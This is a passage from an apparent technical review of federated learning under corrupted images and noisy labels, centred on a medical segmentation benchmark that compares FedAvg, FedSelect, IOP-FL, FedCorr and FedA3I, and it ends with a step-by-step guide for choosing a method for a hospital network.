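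| FedAvg | 90.3 | 70.5 | 87.8 | 65.6 |
| FedAvg with DART | 89.2 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 68.4 |
| FedProx | 91.4 | 72.7 | 88.9 | 70.2 |
| FedProx with DART | 90.2 | 79.0 | 87.1 | 73.9 |
| AugMix at the clients | 89.3 | 82.5 | 84.6 | 76.6 |

Client-side AugMix gave the best results on corrupted images, while DART provided roughly half of its benefit without putting extra load on clients. But with FedAvg on the uneven split, DART lost 4.6 points on clean images and gained only 2.8 on corrupted ones.

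DART can reduce accuracy when data is split more unevenly across clients. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it lowered FedAvg's accuracy on a second set of corruptions from 36.0% to 31.2%. FedProx with DART reached 53.5% on that test, compared with 34.3% for AugMix at the clients, but almost all of that advantage came from FedProx, which scored 53.2% without DART.

Bekdache and Shanbhag also proved a limit on how much accuracy the student can lose on clean images. If $R_t$ and $R_s$ are the teacher's and student's error rates on the clients' kind of data, then for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

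$$R_s\le R_t+\theta(\gamma)+\frac{2}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}+\frac{d}{2}.$$

$\theta(\gamma)$ is the share of public images on which the teacher's two highest class probabilities differ by at most $\gamma$. $\delta$ is the average divergence between the two models' predictions on public images, and $d$ measures how much the public images differ from the clients'. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.02$, the square-root term alone allows 40 percentage points of extra error. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing public images than for predicting accuracy, and it suggests using images that resemble the clients' and that the teacher classifies confidently.

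None of this protects the model from faulty clients during training. The teacher is the model that the clients produced, so the student will copy its mistakes.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained network already recognises edges, textures and shapes, so it may rely less on clients' bad images to learn them. Pretraining helps federated learning in general. *Where to Begin?* (2022) compared random and pretrained starting points on four standard federated datasets. Pretraining raised accuracy by up to 40%, shortened training and reduced the effect of uneven data.

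The evidence that pretraining protects against damaged images is weaker. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Models for Robust Federated Learning for Kidney Stone Type Recognition*, Reyes-Amezcua, Rojas-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) used FedAvg to train a network pretrained on ImageNet. With two clients holding clean images, the best of 100 combinations of local passes and rounds reached 84.1%. They then split each client's data in half to make four clients, corrupted the images at two of them, and reached 77.2%.

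No run started from random parameters, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining helped. The drop of 6.9 points doesn't measure the harm from corruption, because the number of clients also changed and 84.1% was the best of many attempts.

In *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025), starting from a network pretrained without labels raised FedAvg's accuracy after training on data with wrong labels from 60.4% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.3% to 90.7% on PathMNIST. A similar gain on damaged images is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this.

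### Down-weighting, better training or pretraining

Down-weighting adds little computation but may discard rare data. Augmentation keeps all the data and also helps with corruption at test time, but clients must do two to three times as much work. Pretraining can shorten training if a suitable public model exists and every client can use the same network design.

For a few hospitals with poor but readable images, augmentation and a pretrained network are the better first choices because they keep every site's patients in the training data. If a site's images still lower accuracy on trusted data, the server can reduce that site's weight. On phones, where augmentation may require too much computation, plain FedAvg is a reasonable starting point, and DART is worth testing if the main concern is damaged images after deployment.

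None of the papers compares client weights, augmentation and pretraining on the same faulty clients, so these recommendations rest on separate experiments. A suitable test would train with and without each of the three, in all eight combinations. It would also include clients that use augmentation but train alone, a run missing from both AugHFL and RAHFL. One site should have a faulty camera and also be the only site with many images of a rare class, and the experimenter should score that class separately on clean and damaged images.

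## Choosing a defence: a worked case from medical imaging

Most of the comparisons so far used small photos with one label each. A hospital network that outlines tumours has a different problem, because an outline can be wrong in several ways at once. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, a June 2026 benchmark from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, compares FedAvg with four noisy-label methods on real outlines drawn by people and software. Its lead author, Markus Bujotzek, also led the six-hospital lung study.

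### Six datasets and three kinds of error

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC | Lung nodules on CT | 4, by scanner maker | Mostly contours, some missing or extra nodules |
| RIGA | Parts of the optic nerve in retinal photos | 3, by source | Contours |
| GleasonHD | Three classes of prostate tissue under the microscope | 3, at random | Contours, missing or extra regions, confused classes |
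| MouseT | Mouse tumours on micro-CT | 5, by animal | Mostly contours, some missing or extra tumours |
| MMIS | Tumours on MRI | 4, by annotator | Mostly contours, some missing or extra tumours |
| MMIA | Breast tumours on MRI | 4, by medical centre | Mostly missing or extra tumours |

The errors are the three kinds described earlier: misplaced contours, missing or extra structures, and confused classes.

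The noisy labels usually come from a randomly chosen rater or, for MMIA, from software. But for MMIS, the published code (MIC-DKFZ's *A Benchmark Suite for Method Selection in Federated Noisy Label Learning*) assigns each client one rater, which is closer to a network where every hospital has its own staff.

The reference combines several raters' outlines, except on MMIA, where it is an expert's outline. It is least reliable on GleasonHD, where the pathologists disagreed most, so a low score there may partly reflect errors in the reference.

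### Four scenarios and the effective noise rate

The researchers trained every method in four scenarios and always scored it against clean labels:

- Clean: all training labels come from the reference.
- Spread noise: half of the labels at every client are noisy.
- Concentrated noise: half of the clients, rounded up, have only noisy labels.
- All noisy: every training label is noisy.

The four LIDC clients hold 1,281, 218, 475 and 147 samples, and the last two are noisy in the concentrated scenario. The effective noise rate, meaning the share of noisy samples in the whole federation, is

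$$\frac{475+147}{1281+218+475+147}=\frac{622}{2121}=29.33\%.$$

A different pair of noisy clients could have given a rate anywhere from 17% to 83%. Such rates are worth recalculating from the client sizes. For MouseT, the benchmark lists two noisy clients, but its rate of 32.52% is correct only if there are three.

### How FedA3I, IOP-FL and FedSelect work

The benchmark includes FedCorr, the label-correction method described earlier, and three methods that are new here.

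FedA3I targets contour errors. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *FedA3I*, assumed that some annotators draw outlines too wide and others too tight. After a warm-up with FedAvg, each client measures the shared model's loss in a band just inside its outlines and in another just outside. If a client draws too wide, the model disagrees mainly with the inner band, where the client has marked healthy tissue as tumour. The server uses these two losses to sort clients into a "wide" group and a "tight" group. Client $i$'s noise strength $s_i$ is the difference between its two losses, and its share of the weight of its group $G$ is

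$$\frac{s_{\max}-s_i}{\sum_{j\in G}(s_{\max}-s_j)},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest noise strength in the group. The two groups have equal weight by default. These quality weights fully determine the average in the network's last layer and fade out towards the first, where only the amount of data counts.

With 50 simulated clients and artificial contour errors, FedA3I beat FedAvg by 2.0 to 9.4 Dice points (on a scale of 0 to 100, used from here on). But its weighting formula poorly suits the benchmark's three to five clients. The noisiest client in each group gets no quality weight, so in a group of two, the other client gets the group's whole share. For a group of one, the formula gives 0/0, so an implementation needs a special rule.

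IOP-FL gives each client a personal model. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *IOP-FL*, designed it for hospitals with different scanners and patients:

1. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and sends its update to the server.
2. The server averages the updates and improves the shared model.
3. Each client combines its own update with the average one and blends the result with its previous personal model.
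4. The client uses its personal model for its own patients.

The paper writes step 3 as

$$P_k^{t+1}=(1-\tau)P_k^t-\tau\left(\eta_l\nabla_k+\eta_g\nabla_G\right).$$

$P_k^t$ is client $k$'s personal model in round $t$, $\nabla_k$ is the client's own gradient, $\nabla_G$ is the average gradient, $\eta_l$ and $\eta_g$ are learning rates, and $\tau$ controls how much of its old model the client discards each round. The formula is missing something, because at the paper's setting of $\tau=0.9$ it would shrink every parameter by 90% per round even if all gradients were zero. The published code is therefore a safer starting point for implementing IOP-FL.

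A personal model can protect a careful hospital from other hospitals' mistakes, but a careless hospital's model may retain more of that hospital's own mistakes. The original experiments included no deliberate label noise, so they can't show which effect is larger.

*Proxy-Validated Importance-Aware Federated Sample Selection with Meta Learning* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSelect, a method that chooses the records each client trains on. Difficult but useful records can have high losses, just as corrupted ones can, as *Joint client-and-sample selection for federated learning via bi-level optimization* points out. FedSelect therefore learns an importance score from how training progresses, using a small validation set that each client holds back from its own data. The scores also help set the clients' weights.

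With the settings chosen for the benchmark, FedSelect works as follows:

1. Clients train normally for the first 10% of rounds.
2. Each client reserves 10% of its data for validation.
3. It trains on the 75% of samples with the highest importance scores.
4. All clients stay in the federation, though their weights may differ.

FedSelect can't remove all the noise when half of a client's labels are noisy. Even if every sample it discarded were noisy, a third of the remaining ones would still be noisy. The labels reserved for validation may also be wrong, and there can be very few of them. An MMIS client has only 27 to 34 scans, so its validation set has about two or three.

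### Metrics for each type of error

Besides Dice, the researchers used one metric for each type of error:

| Error | Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contours | HD95 | 95th percentile of the distances between the two outlines; lower is better |
| Missing or extra structures | Instance F1 | F1 score for finding separate structures, with even a small overlap counting as a match; higher is better |
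| Confused classes | Class confusion | Share of a class's area or volume that the model gives to another class; lower is better |

Missing structures also affect HD95. If the model outlines nothing where the reference has an outline, or the reverse, the benchmark sets HD95 to 1,000. A typical LIDC sample is a cube with 64-millimetre sides, in which no two points are more than 111 millimetres apart. FedAvg's average HD95 on clean LIDC data was 280, so the penalty must have applied to at least about a fifth of samples. HD95 on this dataset therefore mostly measures missed and falsely detected nodules.

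Instance F1 is not useful for comparing the methods on GleasonHD, because every method scored 1.0 or less out of 100.

The researchers compared each method with FedAvg using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-image differences between the two methods by size and checks whether gains outweigh losses in the ranking. Testing four methods raises the chance of a false positive, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on. For example, IOP-FL's Dice gain under concentrated noise had a p-value of 0.0106, or 0.042 after correction, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

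### FedSelect first, IOP-FL second

FedSelect ranked first overall on Dice, followed by IOP-FL and FedAvg. FedCorr and FedA3I often did worse than FedAvg. The table averages the published Dice scores over the six datasets.

| Method | Clean | Spread noise | Concentrated noise | All noisy | Loss from clean to all noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSelect | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 5.0 |
| IOP-FL | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 4.5 |
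| FedAvg | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 4.8 |
| FedCorr | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| FedA3I | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 3.4 |

Using clean labels helped much more than changing the method. When all labels were noisy, replacing FedAvg with FedSelect added 1.3 points, while replacing the labels with clean ones added 4.8.

The gains also depend on the dataset. On RIGA and MouseT, FedAvg was within 0.4 points of the best method in every scenario. On MMIA with automatic outlines, FedAvg scored 63.1, compared with 67.8 for FedSelect and 69.3 for IOP-FL. FedA3I did badly even on RIGA, which has the contour errors it was designed for. It trailed FedAvg there by 8.5 points with clean labels, so its weighting lowered the score even when there was no noise to correct.

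Only some of the gains were statistically significant. IOP-FL improved Dice significantly in all three noisy scenarios. FedSelect did not improve Dice significantly in any of them, but it did improve instance F1 significantly in all four scenarios, by 0.7 to 1.3 points on average.

The test measures how consistent a gain is more than how large it is. Under concentrated noise, IOP-FL's significant Dice gain averaged only 0.03 points. Its HD95 improvement was also significant in that scenario, although its average HD95 got worse by 5.0. This can happen when many images improve slightly and a few get much worse.

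The ranking also uses average scores that give each dataset equal weight, whereas the tests pool individual images. MMIS supplies only about 2% of those images, so FedSelect's average Dice lead of 2.5 points on MMIS hardly affects the test results. The tests also can't show whether a gain would persist after retraining with new random seeds.

### Why FedCorr loses least from noise

FedCorr lost only 2.7 points between clean and fully noisy labels because its scores on clean labels were low. On MouseT, its score rose from 83.6 with clean labels to 88.3 with noisy ones, and on MMIA it rose from 60.8 to 65.4. FedCorr's several training stages or its corrections probably lowered the clean scores, since noisy labels are unlikely to have helped.

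On the other four datasets, FedCorr lost an average of 6.4 points, compared with 5.5 for FedAvg. The researchers attribute FedCorr's small overall loss to GleasonHD, but it lost 4.1 points there, more than FedAvg's 1.5. FedCorr may be worth testing on tissue images similar to GleasonHD, where it had the highest Dice score in every scenario, but its small average loss doesn't justify choosing it for other images.

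### Noise at whole clients

Concentrated noise lowered the average scores more than spread noise did. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because the two settings' effective noise rates differ. Separating the datasets removes part of this problem. The last two columns show FedAvg's Dice score.

| Dataset | Noisy labels, spread | Noisy labels, concentrated | Score, spread | Score, concentrated |
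|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC | 49.9% | 29.3% | 56.7 | 52.6 |
| MouseT | 49.8% | 32.5% | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| MMIS | 49.2% | 47.5% | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| GleasonHD | 49.8% | 66.6% | 33.5 | 32.4 |
| MMIA | 49.9% | 69.3% | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| RIGA | 49.9% | 74.0% | 92.8 | 89.0 |

On LIDC, MouseT and MMIS, all five methods scored lower in the concentrated scenario even though fewer labels were noisy, so a higher noise rate can't explain the drop. The two scenarios match most closely on MMIS, where the methods lost between 2.5 and 3.4 points.

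One possible reason is that a client with some clean labels can partly correct its own mistakes during local training, while a fully noisy client can't. The scoring may also contribute. Every client counts equally, so the two noisy LIDC clients make up half of the score although they supply only 29% of the training samples. If the model learns to reproduce bad outlines on scans from those two scanner makers, the average falls sharply.

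The evidence is still limited because the researchers tried only one choice of noisy clients per dataset, and on MMIA all five methods scored slightly higher with concentrated noise. A cleaner test would compare giving every LIDC client 29.33% noisy labels with making two clients fully noisy, then repeat the comparison with other pairs of noisy clients.

### The decision guide and its limits

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* turns its rankings into a guide. An asterisk marks a significant gain over FedAvg.

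| Main concern | Clean | Spread noise | Concentrated noise | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contours | FedSelect | FedAvg | FedSelect* | FedAvg |
| Missing or extra structures | FedSelect* | IOP-FL | FedSelect* | FedSelect* |
| Confused classes | FedSelect | FedCorr | FedAvg | FedSelect |
| Overall overlap (Dice) | FedSelect | IOP-FL* | FedSelect | FedSelect |

The row on missing or extra structures has the best statistical support. The contour row depends heavily on GleasonHD, where HD95 values are in the hundreds. When all labels were noisy, FedSelect's HD95 was equal to or better than FedAvg's on five of the six datasets, but FedAvg's advantage on GleasonHD (587 against 610) put it narrowly ahead on average.

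The row on confused classes is too uncertain to use, because it is based on GleasonHD alone. FedAvg's class confusion there was 31.2% with clean labels and 23.8% with concentrated noise, so the noise apparently reduced confusion. The guide recommends FedCorr for spread noise, even though its class confusion of 29.3% was the worst of the five methods. The paper's text also reports no significant gains on this metric, but its results include one for IOP-FL with all labels noisy.

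FedSelect's first place may also partly reflect its batch size. The researchers write that they reduced it to 1 because of limited computing resources, but their table of settings shows this change only for GleasonHD. In one FNBench experiment, changing the batch size alone changed the order of methods. Without GleasonHD, FedSelect's average lead over FedAvg is still 1.2 points, so the change matters little if it affected only that dataset. If it affected all six datasets, the lead can't be credited to sample selection until FedAvg is run with the same batch size.

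Tuning may also have favoured the special methods. The researchers chose their settings by validation scores averaged over all datasets and describe no separate test set. FedSelect had five adjustable settings with three candidate values each, while the comparison lists none for FedAvg. The leads were about one point, so this could affect the ranking.

### Choosing a method for a new federation

A hospital network can use the benchmark's approach on its own data. The steps below start with labels because they offered the largest gain.

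1. **Have a sample labelled twice.** At each site, ask a second person to outline about 50 scans without seeing the existing outlines, and let a third settle serious disagreements. If there are no serious errors in 50 scans, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Include some scans that all sites label, which separates differences between annotators from differences between patients. If errors are rare and harmless everywhere, use FedAvg. If one site stands out, correct its labels before looking for a method that tolerates them.

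2. **Identify the type of error.** Measure contour distance, missing or extra structures, and confused classes separately, and look at examples of each. For slightly misplaced contours, FedAvg is the natural choice unless a later test gives a clear reason to change. Missing or extra structures are a reason to test FedSelect and IOP-FL. If annotators confuse classes, clarify the labelling instructions first, since the benchmark offers no reliable advice on methods for this.

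3. **Reproduce the errors in a simulation.** Use the second person's outlines, or the software's, as noisy labels, and the settled outlines as the reference. Give each simulated client the error rate found at the corresponding site and calculate the effective noise rate. Then spread the same number of errors over all clients. If the best method changes, choose the one that wins with the pattern found in step 1. If the sample is too small to show the pattern, label more scans before deciding.

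4. **Tune FedAvg first.** MIC-DKFZ recommends a trial of only two rounds to check that every client trains, the server combines the models and validation works. After that, tune the learning rate, the number of rounds and the clients' weights, and train with several seeds on both clean and noisy labels. If noise costs no more than the normal variation between seeds, there is little for another method to recover. Otherwise, give FedSelect and IOP-FL the same tuning budget.

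5. **Compare the results at each site.** Include a model that each site trains alone. In the prostate experiments by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, FedAvg averaged 89.3 and separate training 87.8, but one hospital scored 85.9 with FedAvg and 91.8 alone. IOP-FL raised it to 92.2. A site that does better alone is a strong reason to try personal models. Good averages can hide such failures in larger networks too. Vanderbilt University's *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports that the best brain-tumour models generally worked well at 32 institutions but struggled in some cases. If a new method raises the average but harms a site with unusual patients, reject it or keep FedAvg for that site.

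6. **Check computation and secure aggregation.** Measure memory use and training time on the weakest hospital's computer. If FedSelect runs there only with a smaller batch, retest FedAvg with that batch size too. IOP-FL fits secure aggregation well because a client needs only its own update and the average, though it must store a second model. FedA3I needs two losses from each client, and FedSelect's client weights also depend on information about individual clients. If the server may not see such information, IOP-FL is the simpler choice. FedSelect could still select samples locally under ordinary FedAvg weights, but that is a different method and needs its own test. FedSO also hides most client information, but its published tests cover labels for whole images, not outlines.

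7. **Run a pilot.** Apply FedAvg and the chosen method to the same new scans, without using either for treatment, and have experts outline those scans independently. Decide beforehand what gain would justify the extra work. For example, if the difference in Dice between the two methods has a standard deviation of 10 points from scan to scan, detecting an average gain of 2 points takes about 200 scans (for 80% power at the usual 5% level). Sites with rare cases need their own minimum number. If the gain is smaller than planned, or any site gets clearly worse, keep FedAvg and spend the effort on better labels.
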